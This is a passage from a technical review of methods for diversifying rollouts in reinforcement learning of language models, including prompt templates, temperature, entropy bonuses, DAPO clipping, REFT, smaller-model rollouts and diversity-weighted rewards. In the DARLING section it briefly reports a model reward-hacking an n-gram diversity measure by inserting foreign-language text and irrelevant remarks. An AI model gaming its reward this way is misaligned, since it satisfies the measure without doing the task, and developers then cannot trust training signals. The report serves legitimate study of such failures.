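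When several prompts share a question, the developer has to decide whether to compare all the rollouts with each other or only those with the same prompt. Suppose that three of four rollouts succeed under an easy prompt, perhaps one that suggests a useful first step, and one of four succeeds under a hard prompt. If the algorithm pools all eight, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. If it scores each set of four separately, the means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are about 0.43. The advantages are:

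| Prompt | Correct rollouts | Correct, pooled | Wrong, pooled | Correct, separate | Wrong, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Hard | 1 of 4 | +1 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Pooling gives every success the same credit, even though success was much rarer under the hard prompt. The four advantages under the easy prompt add up to +2, and those under the hard prompt to −2, so part of the signal only reflects which prompt the model received. The model cannot choose its prompt, so it can learn nothing from that part. If all four rollouts succeed under the easy prompt and all four fail under the hard one, separate scoring gives no signal, while pooling gives +1 to every rollout under the easy prompt and −1 to every rollout under the hard one.

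Over many updates, these extra pushes mostly average out. But in a single update, they make whichever answers the model happened to sample under the easy prompt more likely, and correct answers it did not sample less likely. Pooling makes more sense when all eight answers update the model under the same prompt, because they then compete for probability given the same input.

### One template per group: PrAg-PO

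In *PrAg-PO* (Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization), Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 8,523 competition mathematics questions. For each question, the training software picked a template at random, and the model wrote a group of eight rollouts with it. Each update covered 32 questions, so with 13 templates in use, a typical update included about 12 of them.

The templates came from published models and evaluation software, and fell into four types. The first required the reasoning and answer to be in separate tags, and the second required only a solution with the final answer in a box. The third began the model's reply with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and the fourth required the model to check its work in a separate section. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers), Lu and colleagues used a chatbot to help expand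 the set to 35. They left out the templates that required checking, because this model's responses already expressed frequent self-doubt and those templates slightly lowered its training accuracy.

Each template had a matching format reward in addition to the reward for a correct answer. For a template with four tags, for example, the format reward might be a quarter of a point for each tag that appeared exactly once. For templates without format requirements, every rollout received the same format reward, which has no effect on advantages.

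Lu and colleagues mainly compared PrAg-PO with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that loosens the upper clipping limit. They ran both DAPO and PrAg-PO with the looser limit and no KL penalty, so the two differ in the templates and their format rewards. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over all questions from five mathematics benchmarks. All models answered under their default template.

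| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

PrAg-PO's average score is about one to five points higher than DAPO's, or one to four points higher when each benchmark counts equally regardless of size. For the distilled model, the best previously published method in the comparison scored 60.5% on the first average and tied with PrAg-PO on the second.

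Some of PrAg-PO's lead may come from the choice of checkpoints. Lu and colleagues tested the models at intervals and reported the best results, so they chose checkpoints using the same benchmarks that gave the final scores. This favours PrAg-PO, because its runs stay stable for longer and so offer more checkpoints to choose from. The choice can matter a lot on small benchmarks. On the 30 questions of a 2024 competition, the distilled model scored 42.0% at step 1,100 and 33.3% at step 1,160. The published standard deviations come from testing the same checkpoint five times, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

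One of the main results is that PrAg-PO trains stably for longer. It continued to improve beyond 2,000 steps in the longest run, while the comparison runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Collapse here means a breakdown in accuracy, often with sharp spikes in entropy, which makes it different from entropy collapse. PrAg-PO delays this collapse, but training can still collapse if it runs long enough. A stronger KL penalty (weight 0.04) also delayed GRPO's collapse but led to much lower accuracy.

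Lu and colleagues explain the stability by splitting the update direction for template k into two parts:

G_k = G_shared + ξ_k

The shared part, G_shared, improves mathematical reasoning under every template, while the template-specific part, ξ_k, depends on the wording and format of one template. Training with a single template repeatedly follows the same ξ_k, and the model can come to rely on details of that template. Averaging over many templates preserves G_shared and shrinks the template-specific parts. If those parts were independent and equally large, averaging over 13 templates would reduce them to about 28% of their size. Lu and colleagues did not measure the two parts. Their evidence for this explanation is the delayed collapse and a smoother entropy curve.

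The format rewards were necessary. When Lu and colleagues removed them but kept varying the templates, the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions every time. Accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. Varied prompts therefore do not guarantee varied answers, because a policy can learn to respond to all of them in the same way if no format reward discourages it.

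Another possible explanation for this ablation's result is that the format reward itself helps training, because it can give the eight answers in a group different scores even when all of them are wrong. A run with only one template and an equally detailed format reward would separate this effect from that of varying the templates. One version of the format reward, which gave no credit if the model wrote 70 or more characters after its boxed answer, caused an early collapse.

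Lu and colleagues also considered whether one especially good template might explain the results. The trained Qwen2.5 model scored about equally well under different templates, which they take as evidence against this. That result shows that the model had become robust to changes of template, but they would have had to train separate models on single templates to find out whether one would have been enough.

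PrAg-PO's effect on the diversity of answers is less clear than its effect on accuracy. The main evidence is an example in which one trained model solves a complex-number problem under three templates. One solution converts the numbers to exponential form, one reduces an exponent modulo 3, and one starts from a complex conjugate and checks its result. All three rely on the same property of cube roots of unity, and Lu and colleagues call them mathematically similar. Token entropy was steadier with PrAg-PO than with DAPO but not consistently higher. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much the rollouts in a group differed in method or meaning.

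### Evolving the system prompts during training

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning can Facilitate Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, sampled answers to each question under several system prompts and rewrote the prompts during training. Each training step used ten questions and three system prompts, with five rollouts per question under each prompt, or 150 in total. The algorithm avoided the pooling problem by subtracting from each rollout's reward the average of the five rollouts for the same question and prompt. It did not divide by the standard deviation.

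The algorithm also used these rollouts to compare the three system prompts. It ranked them by average reward and updated their scores in TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates players' skill from match results. The next step used the prompt with the highest score, including a bonus for uncertainty, and two others picked at random from the ten most recent, so a successful prompt stayed in use while new ones were still tried.

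A fixed copy of the starting model wrote the new prompts. It read successful and failed attempts made with the best of the three prompts, summarised the mistakes, and proposed up to two edits per question. It then combined the proposals into a new version of the prompt. In about one step in five, it also merged advice from several prompts, based on the questions on which each had done best. Final accuracy was slightly higher when the fixed copy wrote the prompts than when the model in training did (52.7% versus 51.0% on one test, and 42.5% versus 41.6% on another).

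The resulting prompts contained general advice and specific mathematical techniques. One instruction was to test small cases after deriving a result. On one problem, the trained model first arrived at 2, then cited this instruction, worked through the cases n = 2 and n = 3, found its mistake and reached the correct answer, 432. Some of the advice was wrong, including a rule about polynomials that treated a lower bound as an exact value. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can find and correct such errors much more easily in a prompt than in a model's weights.

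For mathematics, they trained a small set of weights added to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. They also trained an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Starting model | Evolving prompts only | Training weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
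| HMMT November 2025 (competition) | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME (harder problems) | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Questions requiring search | 6.6 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Combining GRPO with prompt evolution gave the best results on every test, but evolving prompts without any training beat GRPO on two of the three mathematics tests. The combination may therefore outperform GRPO mainly because of the advice in the prompts. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could train the model under several fixed prompts of similar quality, or test the trained model with its original prompt. The search test had only 64 questions, so a lead of 4.4 points is about three questions.

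Zhang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the rollouts, but they did compare results with and without merging advice, which tends to make the prompts more alike. Merging sped up early learning on both tests used for this comparison. Without merging, final accuracy was higher on BeyondAIME (45.1% compared with 42.5%) but slightly lower on HMMT (51.6% compared with 52.7%). These results do not establish that keeping the prompts different is better.

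### Sampling under one prompt and updating under another

A hint can help a model solve a question it would otherwise fail, but users will not supply that hint later. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. If the hint stays in the prompt during the update, the model learns to succeed with help that it will not have in use. Removing the hint before the update makes the data off-policy, because the answers were sampled from a different distribution than the one the update changes.

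Importance sampling can correct for the difference. It weights each answer by its probability under the prompt used for the update, divided by its probability under the prompt that produced it. Suppose a model uses method B in 10% of its answers to a plain question and in 50% when the prompt includes a hint, and otherwise uses method A. An answer with method B gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and one with method A gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Ten answers produced with the hint, five for each method, then count as one answer with B and nine with A, the same mix the model would produce without the hint.

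The correction removes the extra influence that the hint gave to method B. The hint still helps, because it raises the probability that a group of eight contains B from 57% to 99.6%. Without the correction, B counts fully each time and its probability can grow faster, but the gradient no longer matches the average reward on the plain question. *RTPO* (2026) describes the same kind of bias in agents that act on a shortened history while the update uses the full one. The mismatch grows in later turns, as the omitted part gets longer.

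Several methods use hints only where the model needs them. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) adds hints to questions the model has not solved, and weights the resulting answers so that training still optimizes for performance without hints. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) replaces some failed rollouts in the original group with correct ones from the hinted prompt, which it treats as off-policy, using a modified form of importance sampling. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, removes the hint when computing the new policy's probabilities but keeps it for the old policy's, as importance sampling requires.

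The content of the hint also matters. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) argues that hints that reveal parts of the answer create severe mismatches and destabilize training. It uses more general hints instead, and only after ordinary sampling has produced few rewards. The update then applies to the original question.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varied the question itself. GPT-4-Turbo wrote three rewordings of each of 7,498 mathematics questions, and the model in training gave eight answers to each of the four versions. The algorithm pooled all 32 answers to compute advantages, then updated the model as if each answered the original question. Pooling is reasonable here because all the answers update the model under the same wording.

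One example question is how much money to deposit now at 7% annual interest, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 in five years. The model used the standard interest formula for the original question, and for the rewordings it used a quarterly rate, a discount factor and an effective annual rate. It reached $42,409 each time. A rewording can also act as a hint. One of these includes part of the calculation, that the deposit grows by 1.75% per quarter for 20 quarters.

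Before training, the share of questions whose answers all received the same reward was 18.6% lower in the expanded groups for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 13.8% lower for one with four billion. But the expanded groups had 32 answers instead of eight, and larger groups are more likely to have mixed rewards anyway. The average embedding distance also rose, and group size does not explain that increase. Some of it may come from answers that repeat the different wordings of the question without using different methods.

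After training with Le and colleagues' method, the smaller Qwen model had an average pass@32 of 61.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 56.4% with DAPO. The larger model had 68.6%, compared with 64.2%. Le and colleagues also gave GRPO and DAPO 32 rollouts per question, all with the original wording. Their method still led by 1.4 to 6.9 points on two competition benchmarks, so the larger number of rollouts does not fully explain the gain. All runs with 32 rollouts took about four times as long as those with eight.

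The theoretical justification is weaker. Le and colleagues condition the weights on the original question regardless of which version produced the answer, and justify this by assuming that the model gives nearly the same probabilities under all versions. But if that were true, the rewordings would do little to vary the answers, which is their purpose. In their proof that the gradient is unbiased, they divide by the probability under the rewording instead of the original question, as in the example with methods A and B.

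Much of the benefit did not depend on switching prompts. When Le and colleagues kept the rewordings but removed the pooling and the switch to the original question, the two Qwen models still had about half of their gains over the baselines (2.6 of 5.0 points and 2.2 of 4.3).

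## What other ways are there to widen the sampled answers?

Developers can also widen the sampled answers without changing the prompt. They can change how the software picks tokens, how an answer begins, which model writes it, or how the reward treats answers that resemble each other. Changes that apply to every token are easy to make, but their effects are hard to control. Changes to the reward can target whole answers, but developers then need a reliable way to tell whether two answers differ in substance.

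### Higher temperature

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature T. As *Let it Calm* (2025) sets out, the software divides each token's logit by T before it computes the probabilities:

p(v) = exp(l_v / T) / Σ exp(l_u / T)

Here l_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Changing the sampling temperature does not stop the narrowing. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO at different temperatures. The temperature slightly changed the path of the entropy curve, but entropy fell steadily in every run. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how losing entropy under GRPO leads to further loss. As entropy falls, the model samples fewer of the rare tokens whose reinforcement would raise it again.

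The effect of temperature also depends on whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues added 64 extra samples to each batch of 4,096 rollouts. Correct samples drawn at a high temperature raised entropy, while wrong ones made it fall faster than under ordinary GRPO. Their method, SCOPE-RL, therefore keeps only the correct extra samples. It raises the temperature for the extra samples to as high as 1.2 when entropy is below a chosen target, and lowers it to as low as 0.8 when entropy is above the target. SCOPE-RL averaged 54.8% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO.

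High temperatures can also make text incoherent. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, point out that temperature adds randomness at every token, so deviations build up over a long solution. If a higher temperature added a 0.1% chance per token of an unrecoverable error, about 86% of 2,000-token solutions would contain at least one. When Xu and colleagues ran GRPO at a temperature of 1.5, training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply in the later stages.

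Moderate increases in temperature can still help. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) resumed training after entropy had collapsed, and found that a higher rollout temperature beat standard training on nearly all benchmarks. Self-distillation, which trained the model itself to have a smoother distribution, worked even better, so the benefit did not come only from more varied samples.

### Entropy bonuses

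An entropy bonus rewards the model for being uncertain about the next token. It adds a term to the training objective:

J = average reward + λ · H

H is the average token entropy, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the bonus. Choosing λ is difficult. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen mathematics model, average accuracy was 51.7% with λ = 0.01, almost the same as with GRPO without a bonus. Accuracy fell to 51.1% at 0.03 and 47.2% at 0.05.

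*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which small coefficients fail to prevent entropy collapse and large ones make entropy explode. A larger bonus improved accuracy on a harder dataset but reduced it on an easier one. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer. A coefficient that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics, but rose excessively with the same coefficient when the data also included code.

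Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, blame the size of the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B chooses among 152,064 tokens, of which on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. The gradient of the entropy contains the factor 1 + log π, where π is a token's probability, and this factor is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens. Hu and colleagues argue that the entropy bonus therefore puts much of its pressure on tokens that don't belong in the solution, at every step of an answer thousands of tokens long. In their example, a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy towards a uniform distribution.

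The instability is real, but this explanation is incomplete because training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the logits. Luo and colleagues show that the effect of a token's logit on entropy is π(−log π − H), where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy. If H is 0.25, the effect is about 0.14 for a token with a probability of 5% and about 0.00001 for a one-in-a-million token. The push on each very rare token is therefore about 10,000 times weaker. Hu and colleagues caution that their measure leaves out the step from logits to probabilities.

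A bonus on overall entropy also rewards uncertainty whether it reflects useful alternatives or confusion. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that wrong answers generally had higher token entropy than correct ones. Among answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear at 10 of 12 measured endpoints. Preserving entropy everywhere may therefore preserve many of the model's errors.

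### Asymmetric clipping in DAPO

GRPO normally clips changes in a token's probability at 20% in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1, so clipping never restricts its increase.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The rare token can then reach 0.0128 in one batch. The small difference compounds over batches because each new batch measures the change from the latest policy. If a token always rose exactly to its limit, it would need 22 batches to go from 1% to over 50% with the old limit, and 16 with the new one. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit mainly restrained less likely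 choices.

The lower limit restricts how far an update can reduce a token's probability. Loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities towards zero, and a token that the model never samples cannot receive any reward. DAPO therefore leaves this limit unchanged while making it easier for rare tokens to gain probability.

DAPO is also a package of several changes. ByteDance added them one at a time and tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. Together, the changes raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. The looser upper limit contributed only two points, from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The contributions might have differed in another order, but DAPO's overall score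 is weak evidence for the benefit of asymmetric clipping alone.

Like any clipping rule, the looser limit has little effect with only one update per batch, but ByteDance made 16 updates per batch. Loosening the limit too far can reduce accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, upper limits of 40% and 50% reduced average accuracy to about 47%, from 51.6% with ordinary GRPO. The looser limit also doesn't always preserve entropy. In the eight-billion-weight run in *Internalize the Temperature*, DAPO's entropy still dropped sharply early in training. *Magistral* nevertheless found a higher upper limit more dependable than an entropy bonus. The higher limit maintained entropy on mathematics and let it fall on the mixed dataset, where the bonus had made it explode.

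### Exploring the first token

Clipping only affects tokens that the model has already sampled. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) instead forces the model to start its answers in different ways. Mathematical solutions usually begin with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", which indicates little about the method but influences everything after it.

Models give some of these openings much higher probability than others, but the probability has little to do with accuracy. Kim and No tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely had 0.0013%. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when forced to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to start with the twentieth. Choosing the opening at random also changed what came after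 it, since the answers were more diverse in meaning than ordinary samples even after Kim and No removed the first token.

Temperature is a poor way to reach these openings. Raising it to 2 still gives the twentieth most likely token a probability of only about 0.18%, or a 1.4% chance of appearing in a group of eight samples, and it also makes every later token more random.

Kim and No's method, called REFT, works as follows for each question:

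1. List the model's 20 most likely first tokens.
2. Pick four of them at random, all with equal probability.
3. Sample the same number of continuations from each in the ordinary way, which means two per opening in a group of eight.
4. Compute rewards and advantages across the whole group as usual.

The update does not correct for the changed sampling. Importance sampling, described for hints in the previous section, would give an answer that starts with the twentieth token a weight of 0.000013/0.05, or about 0.0003, which would cancel almost all of the exploration. Without the correction, the method no longer follows the exact gradient of the average reward, a bias that Kim and No deliberately accept.

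In GRPO training, REFT raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.8%, and its pass@64 from 69.0% to 71.5%. The average overstates the pass@1 gain because it gives a test with 30 questions the same weight as one with 500. On the three smaller tests, which have 100 questions in total, the model answered eight more correctly. The gains did persist across runs with three random seeds, and REFT also improved two models trained to write code.

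A comparison on GSM8K gives more direct evidence about the choice of method. Kim and No trained a Qwen model with three billion weights and changed only how it produced rollouts:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Different temperatures within each group | 85.1 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.7 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Temperature 2 for the first token only | 85.6 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
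| REFT | 86.3 | 96.1 | 99.4 |

REFT did best on every measure, but the differences were small because the model already solved most problems. It took about as long per step as GRPO, while the earlier diversification methods in the study took 1.3 to 4.8 times as long to produce rollouts.

REFT's main assumption is that unlikely openings are nearly as good as likely ones. This held for the instruction-tuned version of a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, but the base model's accuracy declined as openings became less likely. REFT may therefore reduce accuracy more when training starts from a base model.

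### Rollouts from a smaller model

Another model can also supply the varied answers. Xu and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models catch up with larger ones when given many attempts. On AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model overtook the 8-billion one in pass@k once k reached 32, and the 14-billion one at around k = 200.

Their method, S2L-PO, uses a frozen small model to write rollouts for training a larger one. At first the small model writes the whole group. Its share then falls steadily to zero, by default over the first half of training:

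α = 1 − (i − 1) / (T_mix − 1)

Here i is the current step, T_mix is the last step of the transition, and α is the smaller model's share of the answers in each group. Halfway through the transition, each model writes four answers in a group of eight. The algorithm computes advantages across all eight and updates only the larger model.

Xu and colleagues argue that this produces more coherent variety than raising the temperature does. A small model differs from the large one in the same way at every token, so it can follow an alternative approach from beginning to end. The table shows pass@1 in percent for two of their pairings.

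| Benchmark | 8B, GRPO | 8B, with 1.7B model | 14B, GRPO | 14B, with 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 24.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| MATH-500 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 18.1 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

To test whether diversity explains the gains, Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's rollouts until they were only as diverse as the large model's. With the filtered rollouts, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 14.7% and 12.0% on the two AIME tests, no better than with GRPO. This is fairly strong evidence that adding another model's answers is not enough to produce the gains.

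It is less clear what kind of diversity matters. One of the three measures is the share of distinct final answers, which was 58% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Since each problem has only one correct answer, a higher share mostly means a wider range of wrong answers. The other two measures compare wording. None of the three directly shows that the smaller model uses more solution methods.

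The small model takes less compute to run, and developers can reuse its answers in several training runs. But the answers become stale, because the small model stays the same while the large one changes. When Xu and colleagues used only small-model rollouts throughout training, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and finally declined. Switching abruptly to the large model's own rollouts worked less well than switching gradually. The method requires a suitable smaller model related to the large one, so it may be hard to apply to the smallest model in a family.

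### Rewarding distinct answers

None of these methods changes the reward for each answer, so two correct answers in a group earn the same advantage even if one takes a rare approach. Diversity-weighted rewards give the rarer answer a larger advantage.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING. A trained classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and its new reward is

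reward = quality × diversity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, use embeddings instead of a classifier, and discount answers that resemble the rest of the group:

reward = quality / (1 + sum of cosine similarities to the other answers)

In this example, a model gives four answers to the earlier question about the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. Two pair up the numbers, one adds them one by one, and one gives a wrong result. In DARLING, each pairing answer differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The one-by-one answer differs from all three others, so its diversity is 1. For DRA-GRPO, the example assumes a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two pairing answers and 0.8 between any other two answers. The table shows the rewards and, in brackets, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

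| Answer | Plain reward | DARLING | DRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 1 (+0.25) | 0.67 (+0.08) | 0.28 (+0.07) |
| Pairing, other wording | 1 (+0.25) | 0.67 (+0.08) | 0.28 (+0.07) |
| One by one | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.42) | 0.29 (+0.08) |
| Wrong result | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.21) |

With the plain reward, all three correct answers count equally. DARLING gives the one-by-one answer five times the advantage of a pairing answer. DRA-GRPO favours it by only about 18%, because the embeddings mostly reflect the topic the answers share.

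A diversity-weighted reward can also provide a training signal in a group that would otherwise have none. If all eight answers in a group are correct, and seven use pairing while one adds the numbers one by one, every plain advantage is zero. DARLING gives +0.75 to the unusual answer and −0.11 to each of the others, so training makes pairing less likely even though it is a good method. This preserves variety, but it is only desirable if the rare method is also reliable, because a lucky answer with unusual but faulty reasoning would get the same boost.

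Li and colleagues tested DARLING on everyday requests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to score quality. The average number of answers to the same prompt that differed in meaning was 5.3 before training, 2.1 after GRPO and 5.5 after DARLING. Before DARLING, a larger Llama model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterward, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

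Quality also improved, but only partly because of the diversity reward. Li and colleagues had a language-model judge compare each model's answers with those of a reference model. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 48.7% of these comparisons after GRPO and 55.2% after DARLING. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and GRPO without that division won 52.6%. Omitting the division had little effect on diversity, which rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 distinct answers.

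Averaged over four mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING scored 3.5 points higher on pass@1 and 7.6 points higher on pass@128 than one trained with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

A model can reward-hack the diversity measure. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appear in no other answer, the smaller Qwen model's pass@1 fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. The model had learned to insert text in other languages and remarks about the problem's difficulty. Multiplying diversity by quality does not prevent this, because adding irrelevant text to a correct answer does not make it incorrect.

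A classifier makes such tricks harder but adds work. It has 28 pairs to compare in a group of eight answers. Mathematics also needed its own classifier, which Li and colleagues trained on judgements by a language model with 70 billion weights. The embeddings in DRA-GRPO add less work, increasing the time per training step by about 6%.

The evidence for DRA-GRPO is thinner. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 7,000 questions, with groups of only six answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 56.7%, compared with 54.8% for GRPO. Almost all of the gain came from two more correct answers among the 30 AIME questions and one more among 40 from another competition. The other three benchmarks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues name the small model, small groups and reliance on embeddings as limitations.

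### Scoring a set of answers together

DARLING and DRA-GRPO still score each answer separately. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, give a single score to a whole set:

set score = average reward × diversity of the set

In their experiments, diversity is the share of distinct attempts, or zero if all the attempts are alike. Every answer in a set receives the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of all sets. Applied to the arithmetic question, with three sets of four answers, this gives:

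| Set | Average reward | Diversity | Score | Advantage of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairing | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Three pairing, one one-by-one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Two pairing, one one-by-one, one wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | +0.21 |

The wrong answer in the last set gets a positive advantage, while four correct answers in the first set get a negative one. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because a failed attempt at something new may lead to a success later. This is also the method's main risk, since a shared score does not distinguish promising failures from useless ones. They prove for a simplified one-step task that once a successful action is likely enough, the objective no longer pushes the policy towards repeating that action alone.

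The experiments used small worlds in which an agent moves between rooms and follows instructions, along with a task of finding triangles in a graph. In one of the worlds, the agent succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 73% for the best standard method without an added exploration bonus. On the triangle task, it found more different triangles than an agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, but slightly fewer of its attempts were valid. Diversity is easy to define in these tasks, for example by which rooms the agent visits, but there is no such obvious measure for long written solutions.

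*Poly-EPO* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning in language models. It replaces each answer's usual advantage with a "marginal set advantage", so developers can keep their existing algorithms. The paper also shows that if the set score were simply pass@k, wrong answers would always have a negative advantage, removing the incentive to try something new that doesn't succeed immediately.

### Compared with varying the prompt

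Varying the prompt, as PrAg-PO does with its templates, doesn't require a second model or a measure of diversity. Like REFT and rollouts from a smaller model, it makes one change that can affect the whole answer, whereas raising the temperature makes many small, unrelated changes.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt variation | The instructions | Writing prompts and, in some cases, format rewards | The model answers every prompt in the same way |
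| Higher temperature | Every token draw | Almost none | Incoherent text, and entropy still falls |
| Entropy bonus | The objective, at every token | Tuning for each dataset | Entropy collapses anyway or explodes |
| Looser upper clipping | How far a batch can raise rare tokens | Almost none | Little effect with one update per batch |
| REFT | The first token | Almost none | Worse answers if unlikely openings are weaker |
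| Smaller-model rollouts | Who writes the early answers | A second model, though a cheap one | Stale data |
| DARLING | Each answer's reward | A classifier and many comparisons | Novelty without quality if the measure is superficial |
| DRA-GRPO | Each answer's reward | An embedding network | Embeddings miss differences in method |
| Polychromic objective | The reward of a set | A diversity measure suited to the task | Wrong answers gain from the set they are in |

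Developers can combine several of these methods because they act at different points in training. REFT improved results with both GRPO and DAPO, and PrAg-PO uses DAPO's looser clipping.

Hu and colleagues' method, Info-GRPO, combines a prompt change with entropy control. In each group of 16 rollouts, eight use the original question and eight add a line that names a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. The objective slightly raises entropy for the original question and lowers it when the prompt contains a seed. This is meant to make the model follow one approach confidently for each seed, and different approaches for different seeds. The meaningless seeds worked better than explicit hints, which Hu and colleagues believe constrained the model's reasoning style.

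On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 45.0% with GRPO to 49.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. One possible weakness is that the objective does not directly require different seeds to produce different answers, so a model could lower its entropy just as well by giving the same confident answer to every seed. Hu and colleagues report that the outputs varied closely with the seeds, so this apparently did not happen in their runs.

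## Does wider sampling make a model reason better?

RLVR makes a model more likely to give a correct first answer, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by giving trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. If the trained models lose solutions because training narrows the range of answers they sample, wider sampling during training should preserve some of those solutions. Methods that reward unusual answers seem to preserve them, but raising entropy alone often does not help.

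### Two meanings of "better"

A model can improve by giving a correct first answer more often (pass@1), or by solving more problems within many attempts (pass@k at a large k). Suppose one model always solves 60 out of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each of the 100 in 40% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 60 and the second about 40. With eight attempts, the first still solves 60, while the second solves about 98.

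The relevant measure, pass@1 or pass@256, depends on whether anything can pick out the correct answer from many samples. A patient who asks about a drug reads one answer, so only pass@1 matters. Software that writes 256 versions of a program and tests them all benefits from a high pass@256. Success over many attempts also matters for further training, since GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if it appears in the group of answers sampled for a prompt.

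*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls training "sharpening" if it raises pass@1 but barely changes or lowers pass@k at larger k, and "expansion" if it also raises pass@k at large k. The two differ in degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Expansion therefore means that correct answers that practically never appeared before training now appear within a realistic number of attempts.

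### The case for sharpening

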